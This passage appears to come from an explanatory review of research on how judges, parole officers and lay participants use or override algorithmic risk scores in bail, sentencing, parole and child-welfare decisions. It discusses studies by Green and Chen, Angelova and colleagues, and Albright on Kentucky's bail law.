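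A score might also change how heavily people weigh a given risk against a defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested this with 2,140 online participants. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home improvement loans.

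The researchers needed to know how risky each defendant seemed to the people making decisions. Asking the same participants for both an estimate and a decision might have made them all think harder about risk, whether or not they saw a score. So the researchers had some participants only estimate risk and others only make decisions. Within each group, some saw a score and others didn't. The researchers then used the average estimate for each defendant as a stand-in for the risk that the deciders had in mind, averaging separately for those who saw a score and those who didn't.

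Let r be perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so that r = 3 means 30 per cent. The researchers fitted a logistic regression in which the log-odds of detention were:

- without a score: −2.74 + 0.60r
- with a score: −3.88 + 0.87r

Each extra ten percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when people saw no score and by 2.39 when they saw one. At a perceived risk of 30 per cent, seeing a score lowered the chance of detention from about 28 to 22 per cent. At 60 per cent, it raised the chance from about 70 to 79 per cent. At about 42 per cent, the chance was the same with or without a score.

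If preventing misconduct is the only aim, a steeper line is an improvement, because detention then goes more reliably to the people who seem riskiest. In the researchers' simulations, this change alone raised the share of decisions that matched the outcome from 57.7 to 60.4 per cent. It also lowered detention overall, but more for white defendants than for black defendants, who had higher perceived risk on average, so the gap in their detention rates widened from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Green and Chen object that courts must also protect liberty and avoid needless hardship, and that a tool that makes risk count for more changes policy without anyone deciding to change it.

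In the loan experiment, seeing a score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. They refused about as many loans as before, because the score also made them stricter at every level of perceived risk. Their threshold for refusal moved, but there was little sign that risk had more influence on which applicants they refused. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed.

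Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Risk affected decisions more among those who had seen a score than among those who had not, yet those who had seen one expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

One weakness is that the group's average risk estimate stands in for the risk each decider perceived. People who see the same score tend to give similar estimates, so the average is probably closer to each decider's own estimate when a score is shown. A more accurate stand-in makes the fitted line steeper even if no individual has started to care more about risk. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that participants merely became more confident in their estimates. Some of the rise from 1.82 to 2.39 could still come from the method. The loan result is harder to explain this way, since participants refused about the same number of applicants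 while believing them far safer.

### Predicting before seeing the score

Fogliato and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to see the risk score from the start or to make their own prediction first and then revise it after seeing the score. Those who predicted first finished closer to the score, 13.3 points away on average, compared with 16.1 points for those who saw it from the start. Anchoring should have produced the opposite result, with people who saw the score from the start finishing closer to it.

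Perhaps people who see a gap between their own number and the algorithm's try to close it. Participants who committed first said they had revised their risk estimates in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. This difference also makes it less likely that commitment explains the 7 per cent figure from Grgić-Hlača's experiment, where everyone answered before seeing the advice and could look at their earlier answer while revising it.

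Committing to a prediction before seeing the risk score made no difference to accuracy. Participants' yes-or-no predictions were right 57.6 per cent of the time if they committed first and 57.4 per cent if they didn't. Since 42 per cent of the offenders had a new arrest, predicting "no" for everyone would have done just as well. Fogliato and colleagues report that participants did predict better when they committed first in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen (2019), *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

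Two experiments that disagree are weak evidence for a rule about the order in which officials should see information. Distance from the score is also a questionable test of bias when the score is more accurate than the person, because the person is then usually right to move towards it. Anchoring would do most harm when the score is wrong and the reviewer has evidence of that. Fogliato's participants had no such evidence, and the vignettes gave them less detailed arrest histories than the algorithm used.

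### Following the score for some people and not others

A reviewer who moves her estimate halfway towards every score will lose some of the scores' ordering. If she moves further for some defendants than for others, she can also add errors of her own, because she may rank two defendants differently even though they have the same score and the same risk. One possible cause is selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believed.

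The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. According to Green and Chen's summary, seeing a risk assessment made judges more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. One possible explanation is that judges see poverty as a reason for leniency when they are thinking about blame, but as a warning sign when a score has turned their attention to risk.

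Green and Chen point out that this design only compares decisions made with and without the assessment, so it cannot show whether the judges gave more weight to risk or changed their estimates of it. The same limit applies to a smaller experiment in which 83 law students, after seeing an assessment, gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Even so, the result with judges deserves more weight than any single result with laypeople, because sentencing is the judges' job and the assessment moved their decisions in opposite directions for richer and poorer defendants.

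In their first experiment, Green and Chen looked for a similar pattern by race. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, participants gave it equal weight for black and white defendants. When it was higher, they gave it a weight of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. They also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30 per cent of predictions about black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants.

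These weights alone would not reorder many cases. Suppose a black defendant and a white defendant both have a score of 40 per cent, and people who don't see the score would put both at 30 per cent. People who see it would, on average, estimate 36.8 per cent for the black defendant and 35.4 per cent for the white defendant. That gap of 1.4 points would change the order only when the cases are nearly tied. But ties are common when a tool has six levels or three bands, and a reviewer breaking them would tend to put black defendants first.

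Some of the racial difference seems to come from double counting. Participants were more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, which the score already took into account, and black defendants in the data had longer records on average. Once the researchers controlled for such facts, race had no separate effect on departures from the score. Race still affected how far participants followed a score that was higher than unaided estimates.

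The racial pattern is plausible but unsettled. If race made no difference, a gap in weights as large as the one between 0.68 and 0.54 would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. However, they had decided in advance to count only results that chance would produce less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so a real effect of this strength could have failed their test. Their algorithm also used race as an input, unlike Green and Chen's. The pattern comes from comparing separate groups of participants, so it can't show that any of them followed a score because it confirmed what they already thought.

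### Why over-use is hard to detect

Over-use, or automation bias, means following a wrong score despite having evidence that should have changed the reviewer's mind. These experiments could hardly detect it, because participants had no information that the algorithm lacked, so those who copied the score did best. To test for over-use, a researcher would have to give participants an important fact that the algorithm lacks, such as a credible threat against a witness, and see whether they act on it.

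In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, but they base this more on court records than on experiments. Green and Chen cite research that gives some reason for caution about experts in general. In some of it, incorrect algorithmic predictions made expert judgements worse, and in some, experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did.

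Incentives may matter more than trust in whether people follow a program's advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants became more responsive to the advice when they were paid to agree with it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or for avoiding one kind of mistake in particular. Paying for agreement is the counterpart of the penalty for departing from a label in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If a police force or a court rewards agreement with the tool, its officials may agree more often without trusting it more, and they will then repeat its mistakes along with its correct predictions.

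### What a vignette leaves out

Most of the participants in this research were not officials. Green and Chen argue that experiments with laypeople are still informative, because judges show many of the same biases and because earlier experiments of this type matched what other researchers later saw in courts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose laypeople because judges differ in their experience with scores and their attitudes to jail, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of advice. That is a fair reason to use laypeople to test whether advice can have any effect, but the results don't show how large the effect would be on an experienced judge.

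The experimental task is also much quicker and cleaner than the real one. Half of the assessments in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment took ten seconds or less. Bail hearings can be short too, but the judge listens to lawyers, sees the defendant and may have police reports and victims' statements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that vignettes contain only consistent and relevant facts, which probably makes unaided people perform better than they would with a messy file. But vignettes also leave out the private information that could make an official right to override the score. These two omissions bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

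Participants in these experiments face almost no blame for a wrong prediction. In Green and Chen's first experiment, a participant could lose at most eight cents on a prediction, and the penalty was the same for overestimates and underestimates. A real judge faces more blame, mostly for releases that turn out badly.

Among the drug offenders in Fogliato and colleagues' Pennsylvania data, judges imprisoned 68 per cent of those charged with felonies and 21 per cent of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups had similar rearrest rates (47 and 45 per cent). Participants predicting rearrest treated the two groups much more alike. The judges may have been punishing the more serious offence, so the participants' predictions are poor evidence of how judges would sentence.

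Of the things these experiments leave out, caseload matters most for understanding how reviewers misorder cases. Participants considered one person at a time and could call as many people dangerous as they liked. Researchers can rank the answers afterwards, as Lin and colleagues did, but an officer with three files and one place to give can compare the files directly. She might order them better than someone who rates each file alone, or she might give the place to whichever case she read last.

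## Court and parole records of overruled scores

In the experiments, participants had no useful private information, so overriding the score was almost bound to make their predictions worse. Real judges might do better, because they see the whole file and have more to lose from a mistake. Researchers can check this against court records, which show how the defendants those judges released behaved.

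### Judges and an algorithm they never saw

Some researchers have compared judges with an algorithm that played no part in their decisions. This shows how well judges rank defendants on their own, but not how they use a score. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and compared its rankings with the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such algorithms can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, as the judge in the earlier example did when she put a man charged with assault ahead of a riskier car thief.

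Judges may have ranked some defendants differently from the model because they knew something the data left out. To study how judges decide, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Such a model captures a judge's habits but not her reasons for departing from them in a particular case. If those reasons were good, her actual decisions should be better than the ones the model predicts for her. The researchers drew on this exercise for their conclusion, mentioned earlier, that judges respond to noise.

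*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2024) uses a stricter standard for finding that a judge makes mistakes. A judge fails its test only if her decisions don't fit accurate beliefs about risk, even after allowing for private information and her own view of how bad each kind of error is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share may be higher, because a judge passes if such an explanation could account for her decisions, even if it isn't true.

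Some apparent noise may also reflect information that researchers lack. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of judges in Harris County, Texas, found that a few simple conditions could summarise a substantial part of their behaviour. The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of the decisions that their analysis couldn't explain. Every one involved an error in the data, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or case details that the judge had mentioned but nobody had recorded in a usable form. So judges often have a reason for an odd-looking decision, but only data on outcomes can show whether those reasons help to predict misconduct.

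### A bail court with a score and many overrides

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have a score. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk tool. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The algorithm always recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6. It recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants and release for the rest, usually with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

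The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the details of the charge and the defendant's address. A pretrial services officer could add aggravating factors, most often a perceived threat to other people, and could recommend overriding the algorithm. Officers recommended an override in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

Judges generally made their decision from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended. The court is unusually easy to study because the report contains most of what the judge knew. But these judges had less private information than judges who hear real argument from both sides, so the results may be less favorable to judges than results from other courts would be.

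The recommendation did influence the judges, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detain. But they still overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. Since far more defendants had a recommendation of release, the harsh overrides outnumbered the lenient ones, by 3,784 to 3,142. (These figures count a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail because he didn't pay bail.) The algorithm would have released about 58 per cent of the people who stayed in jail. In effect, the judges released some 3,000 defendants whom the algorithm ranked as the highest risks and detained a slightly larger number whom it ranked lower.

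### Estimating what the detained would have done

Of the defendants judges released against a recommendation to detain, 29 per cent missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14 per cent of those released in line with a recommendation. This gap is what one would expect if the score works, and it doesn't show that judges were wrong to release the first group and jail others instead. Those choices were good if the people jailed were even riskier, but nobody observed what those people would have done if released.

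The researchers estimated it using the extrapolation described earlier, which works only if judges receive similar defendants. The court ran 24 hours a day and judges worked rotating shifts, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determined which judge each one got. Angelova and colleagues checked that judges received similar defendants within the same shifts and periods.

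Extending the line through all 62 judges gives an estimate that 14.7 per cent of defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the court had released everyone. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5 per cent of defendants, and the same method gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent if the court had released only them. Repeating this at other cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70 to 100 per cent.

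Suppose one judge released 84.5 per cent of her defendants and 16 per cent of those released committed misconduct. At the same release rate, the algorithm's ranking would give a misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent, so her ranking added 2.2 percentage points. Her rate was also higher than the 14.7 per cent expected if defendants were released at random, which is the same however many are released because random selection doesn't change the mix of defendants.

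### How the judges compared

On average, the judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rates, a difference equal to 15 per cent of the average rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, 10 per cent did better, and 69 per cent did worse than a lottery. They calculate that following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

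Those figures are from the September 2023 working paper. The version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025 keeps the 90 and 10 per cent figures, and in it Angelova and colleagues still conclude that most judges' overrides are no better than random.

When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who were one point above the algorithm in the earlier half averaged 0.69 points above it in the later half, so their results were not just luck. But the estimate for any single judge is usually too imprecise to show whether she beats the algorithm, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would have trouble identifying them from data like these.

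The 90 per cent is compatible with Rambachan's 20 per cent because the two studies count judges by different criteria. Rambachan counts a judge only if neither private information nor how she weighs the possible errors could explain her decisions. Angelova and colleagues count any judge who would have done better, on average, by following the score. A judge with real but weak private information could pass Rambachan's test and still be among the 90 per cent.

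The judges also seem to have seen a less detailed version of the algorithm's ranking. The algorithm gave each defendant up to 30 points for new arrests, but the report reduced these to a score from 1 to 6, and a judge who wanted the detailed number had to add up the points herself. Some of the judges' disadvantage may therefore come from this loss of detail. But the tool was also a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, misconduct fell by another 0.4 percentage points and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

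### Worse than the algorithm, or worse than chance?

The lottery result is the weaker of the study's two results. In the working paper's alternative estimates, it changes a good deal with the method and the type of misconduct.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
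| No adjustment for shift and period | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

The lottery comparison depends heavily on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7 per cent with everyone released, only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. That is implausible, because they had on average about twice as many prior arrests as the people released. The flexible curve puts the rate for everyone at 13.5 per cent, which implies an even less plausible 2 per cent or so for the jailed group. The 14.7 per cent estimate also has a standard error of one percentage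 point, so the true rate could easily be 15.9 per cent, in which case the judges as a group would have done exactly as well as a lottery.

The algorithm keeps its advantage over the judges even under much more pessimistic assumptions. Judges released 88 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and about 14.4 per cent of those released committed misconduct. For the algorithm's advantage to disappear, roughly 27 per cent of the 12 per cent whom judges detained would have had to commit misconduct if released. That would make them almost twice as risky as the people with the same recommendation whom judges released, and nearly as risky as the defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain. This is a rough calculation from the study's summary figures, but it shows how good the judges' private information would have to be. A judge might have information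 that good about a few dangerous people among many with low scores, but judges are unlikely to have had it in 3,784 cases.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a low-skill group, who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm, and a high-skill group of everyone else. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. The high-skill judges, who heard about a fifth of the cases, had misconduct rates 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above it. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree did not clearly differ between the groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the study covered only 62 judges and tested several characteristics, so that result needs confirmation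 elsewhere.

Both groups also treated the recorded facts similarly. For example, at the same score, high-skill judges were 13 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole, and low-skill judges were 15 points less likely. The algorithm already includes probation and parole status, so both groups were probably counting it twice.

Much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, the researchers modeled the decisions of the high-skill and low-skill judges from the recorded facts and used each model to decide whom to release. The two models did almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they departed from their usual rules for good reasons. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual rules every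 time.

Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes involved facts in the report that the algorithm didn't use. When the score and other recorded facts were the same, low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address, while high-skill judges were 3 points less likely. But an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misconduct. Aggravating factors did predict misconduct, yet low-skill judges were 2 points more likely to release defendants who had them, after controlling for the officer's recommendation. They also gave less weight than high-skill judges to a charge of violence against an adult.

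Only 3 per cent of defendants had an out-of-state address, so a training course on such addresses would fix very little. Low-skill judges did worse than the algorithm by 3.5 points. Their habits with the recorded facts explain 0.7 of those points, and adding the other facts in the report raises this to 1.0. The remaining 2.5 points come from decisions that follow no pattern the researchers could find. This inconsistency is harder to correct through training because no single wrong belief causes it.

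Money bail may be one source of the misordering. When a judge sets bail, whether the defendant goes free depends on his finances, which the report doesn't cover. If she sets the same bail for two men, the riskier one may pay and the safer one stay in jail, even though she ranked them correctly. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, and they performed especially badly when they did.

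High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim as conditions of release. If those conditions prevent misconduct, they may explain part of these judges' lower misconduct rates. The researchers treat each decision as a choice between release and detention, so they can't fully separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of choosing the right people to release.

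A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. High-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while low-skill judges said they gave more weight to race. The sample is small, and judges may not know or admit what influences them.

### After another defendant's violent arrest

The clearest evidence of judges responding to noise comes from hearings that followed a shocking case. Angelova and colleagues looked at how judges treated unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on release awaiting trial. Such a case gave the judge almost no information about the later defendants, because these arrests are rare and a different judge had usually released the person.

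Over the next four shifts, judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points, but they were back to normal by the fourth. The fall came from the low-skill judges, whose rates dropped by 5.6 points, while the high-skill judges' rates hardly moved. In a graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the low-skill judges' release rate was lowest two shifts after the case, when it was down about 12 points. The difference between the two groups is suggestive but not certain, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

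Psychologists would attribute this partly to salience, which is how strongly something draws attention, regardless of its value as evidence. A murder by someone on release is highly salient and easy to remember, so a judge may overestimate how often such murders happen. People who rely on a related shortcut, representativeness, judge how likely someone is to do something by how closely he resembles the typical person who does it, and neglect how rare the behaviour is even among people like him. A defendant who looks like the man in last week's murder case then seems dangerous, although almost no one who looks like that man will ever kill anyone.

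The pattern of detentions fits both ideas. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. They fell by about 9 points for people on probation or parole and by less than 4 for everyone else.

The extra detentions fell mainly on people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A judge who had only become more cautious would have started by detaining more of the defendants with the highest scores. This judge also ranked some lower-risk people as riskier than before, and some of them went to jail when a similar defendant a week earlier had gone home. The researchers found no improvement in the behavior of the people she still released, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

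### Could the judges have had another aim?

A judge who appears unskilled may have been pursuing a different aim from the only one the law in this city allows. The researchers therefore looked for signs that judges had other aims.

The judges as a whole look worse when only violent arrests count, as the table shows, whereas low-skill judges should look better on that measure if they cared mostly about violent crime and were willing to tolerate missed court dates. The judges do best on missed court dates, but even there about three quarters did worse than the algorithm, though only a fifth did worse than a lottery. When each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, more than 90 per cent of the low-skill judges also did worse than the algorithm.

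The low-skill judges were not accepting more misconduct in order to treat racial groups more equally. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct risk. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm.

To check for other kinds of favouritism, the researchers compared judges with the algorithm separately for younger and older defendants, for more and less educated defendants, and for those facing more and less serious charges. General leniency towards the young, for example, could not explain why a judge did worse than the algorithm among young defendants alone. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

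The remaining possibility is that judges have aims that apply to all the groups. A judge might release a risky man because he has a job to lose or children to look after. She may have predicted his behaviour perfectly, in which case the study would be wrong to call her a poor predictor. But by the only standard the law allows her, she would still have jailed the wrong defendant in his place. A hidden aim would therefore change the explanation of the 2.4 points more than the figure itself.

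### Overrides by parole officers in Georgia

Overrides look better in parole records, although the evidence is weaker. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) uses the records of more than 25,000 people whom Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 meant high and 9 or 10 meant specialised, but the parole officer could change the level. Unlike detained defendants, everyone on parole was in the community, so the researchers could see whether police arrested each person again within three years.

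The analysis concentrated on 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. Officers followed the algorithm for 74 per cent of them, raised the level for 15 per cent and lowered it for 11 per cent.

| | Followed the algorithm | Raised the level | Lowered the level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest within three years | 62% | 55% | 63% |
| Average earlier convictions for violence | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
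| Average earlier arrests for drugs | 1.89 | 1.26 | 2.02 |
| Average years in prison | 1.66 | 2.49 | 1.83 |

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that raising the supervision level reduced new arrests and that lowering it made no significant difference. If they are right, the officers were moving supervision away from people on whom it had little effect and towards people whom it helped. No risk score can do this by itself, because the person at greatest risk isn't always the one who would benefit most from help, as the earlier example of police protection showed.

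But the raw figures would look much the same if the officers had chosen safer people. The people they moved up had fewer earlier arrests for drugs and property crime, were slightly older and had spent longer in prison, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again under any level of supervision. If that explains the 55 per cent, the officers gave extra supervision to people with a lower risk of arrest than those they left where they were. That would be the wrong priority if the aim is to prevent new arrests of any kind.

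The people officers moved up also had more convictions for violence. An officer who cares most about preventing violence could reasonably put them first, even if they are less likely to be arrested for something minor. The study's measure of reoffending counts misdemeanour and felony arrests equally, so it can't show whether that choice helped prevent violence.

Random assignment of parole officers would help separate the effect of supervision from the effect of who was chosen. Assamidanov and Powell rely on it, but their description of it is confusing. They say parolees are often not assigned to officers at random and that their research introduces random assignment, yet they analyse records of people released years earlier. The paper is also a draft, and one of its two authors works for the department that supervises the parolees. The result may still be right, but it deserves less confidence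 than the findings on bail.

Even if each harsh override reduced arrests, the officers may not have ordered cases well at a fixed capacity. Near the boundaries they raised the supervision level for 1,254 people and lowered it for 941, so they used more supervision than the algorithm recommended, and the extra hours could account for part of any benefit.

### When staff catch a wrong score

Child-welfare staff appear to have done better than the bail judges in one important respect. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the system display a miscalculated score. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed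 score was wrong.

The hotline and bail studies measure different abilities, so their results don't conflict. The hotline staff could do well by noticing when a score didn't fit a family. For that they needed a rough idea of the correct score, but they didn't have to predict better than it. The bail judges were compared with an algorithm that was working as intended, so they could outperform it only by using private information that predicted misconduct or by weighing the recorded facts better.

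The staff could probably also spot errors in a score more easily than the bail judges could. They had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's history, so they knew things about the case that didn't come from the score. The judges mostly read one report, with the score printed on it, and decided before the defendant appeared. If a clerk had left out half of a man's arrests, that report would have given the judge little reason to suspect it.

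## What changed when Kentucky and Virginia gave judges scores

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who always had a risk score, so the judges' records cannot show how they would have ranked defendants without one. To learn that, researchers have to compare similar cases that judges decided with and without a score or label.

One such comparison uses the date a new policy takes effect. Suppose a law gives judges a score in June and the share of defendants they release rises from 50 to 62 per cent. The score may not have caused all 12 points, because police might have arrested fewer dangerous people that summer. But if the law covers only some defendants, researchers can compare them with the rest. If the release rate for the rest rose from 40 to 43 per cent, three of the 12 points probably had another cause, which leaves nine for the score. This method, called difference-in-differences,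 assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, which is more plausible if their release rates moved together before it.

Researchers can also estimate a label's effect by comparing defendants just below and just above a cutoff. If the label changes from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, defendants with 13 and 14 points have similar records but different labels, so a sudden jump in how judges treat them probably comes from the label. This method, called regression discontinuity, measures the effect only for people near the cutoff, and it fails if something else changes at the same score.

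### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In early 2011, Kentucky judges made bail decisions by phone. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer described the defendant and the alleged incident to a judge, who decided in a few minutes. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a 12-question checklist. On 8 June, a new state law, House Bill 463, began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. The checklist's questions, points and risk levels stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

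Albright compares defendants who gained a recommendation with those who did not, using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She calls bail lenient if the defendant doesn't have to post money. Among people at low or moderate risk, the share who got lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, with no similar rise among people at high risk. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out.

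The legislature asked for much more leniency than judges had been giving. About 90 per cent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but only 32 per cent of all defendants had been getting lenient bail. A cutoff of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched judges' existing practice. Even after the law took effect, judges rejected roughly half of the recommendations.

The law seems to have changed how many people got lenient bail more than it changed how judges ranked them. The share who got it rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Lenient bail became steadily less common as scores rose from 0 to 5, but judges hardly followed the score's order within the moderate band, where people with 6 points and people with 13 got lenient bail about equally often. Albright's explanation is that a defendant with almost no record is easy to recognise on a short call, while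 differences between people with several risk factors are harder to notice.

### The gap between 13 and 14 points

After the law took effect, only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail. Defendants with 13 points, just below the cutoff, were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get it. The recommendation did not cause the whole gap, because people with 14 points also had a "high" label and more of them had an earlier felony conviction.

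Both of those differences existed before June 2011, so Albright subtracts the earlier gap from the later one. She also measures the gap between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same.

| Boundary | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
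| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The 6.2 points may still be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright uses the gap at the lower boundary to estimate how often judges were already using the levels. If every judge had been using them all along, the gap should have stayed the same. It was 80 per cent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases.

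The other 20 per cent of cases gained a label and a recommendation together. At the upper boundary, the label could account for at most 8.1 points (the earlier gap of 6.5 divided by 0.8). Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.6, from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of about 30 to 40 per cent over the 16 per cent base.

That range understates the uncertainty. It reflects uncertainty about how much the label mattered but not about the measured gaps themselves, and the earlier gaps come from less than three months of decisions. The percentages also make the change sound larger than it was. Among 100 defendants close to the cutoff, five or six got lenient bail because of the recommendation. A change of this size near the cutoff is compatible with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects"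 on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Albright's estimate for these marginal cases has fallen as she has revised the paper. It was 50 per cent in the March 2024 version and is 40 per cent in another. In the April 2025 version, she still finds a rise of about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole, but treats it as an upper limit because some judges may have ignored the risk levels before.

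### Was it blame?

Most judges already knew the risk level, so Albright attributes the result to judges facing less blame for visible mistakes. Once the legislature had recommended release, a judge could point to the recommendation if a defendant she released was arrested again. Albright cites reports that after New York changed its bail law, judges there often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

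One objection is that the recommendation may have given judges new information about risk. A risk level is not a probability, so a judge might take a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant as a sign that his risk is lower than she had assumed. Albright partly answers this by looking separately at people charged with misdemeanours who scored 0, with no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions. Judges would hardly have needed a recommendation to see that these people were low risk, and 66 per cent of them were already getting lenient bail. That share still rose by about 15 percentage points.

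That result makes new information an unlikely explanation for the whole effect, but blame isn't the only other possibility. Some judges may have thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy and followed it out of duty. Others may have followed it because agreeing took less effort than giving a reason. Albright doesn't measure blame directly and claims only that the results are consistent with it. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's page for her paper gives a broader explanation, a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could also include duty and effort.

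If the judges had learned something about risk, they might have ranked defendants better. If they only felt safer releasing people, they could have released more people while ranking defendants as poorly as before. Albright measures only the bail decision, so her estimates don't show whether the additional people who got lenient bail were the right ones.

### The same score in different courts

In her 2024 version, Albright also reported that black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score. The main reason was that judges who saw more black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation, perhaps because they expected it to give them less political cover.

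Differences in how often judges follow recommendations could put cases in the wrong order across a state, even if every judge ranked her own defendants perfectly. Suppose one judge follows nearly all recommendations and another follows few. A man with 12 points may go home from the first judge's court while a man with 3 points stays in jail because the second judge set bail he can't pay. Neither judge would notice, because neither sees the other's cases.

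The April 2025 version drops this analysis and uses race only as a control variable. The Minneapolis Fed's abstract doesn't mention race either. Albright doesn't explain the change, which doesn't mean she has withdrawn the finding, but it would be unwise to cite it as her current view.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by Megan Stevenson, was the first study of the Kentucky law. According to Albright, it too found that uneven responses across the state could widen racial gaps. Stevenson followed bail outcomes over time to measure the law's overall effect, while Albright tries to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

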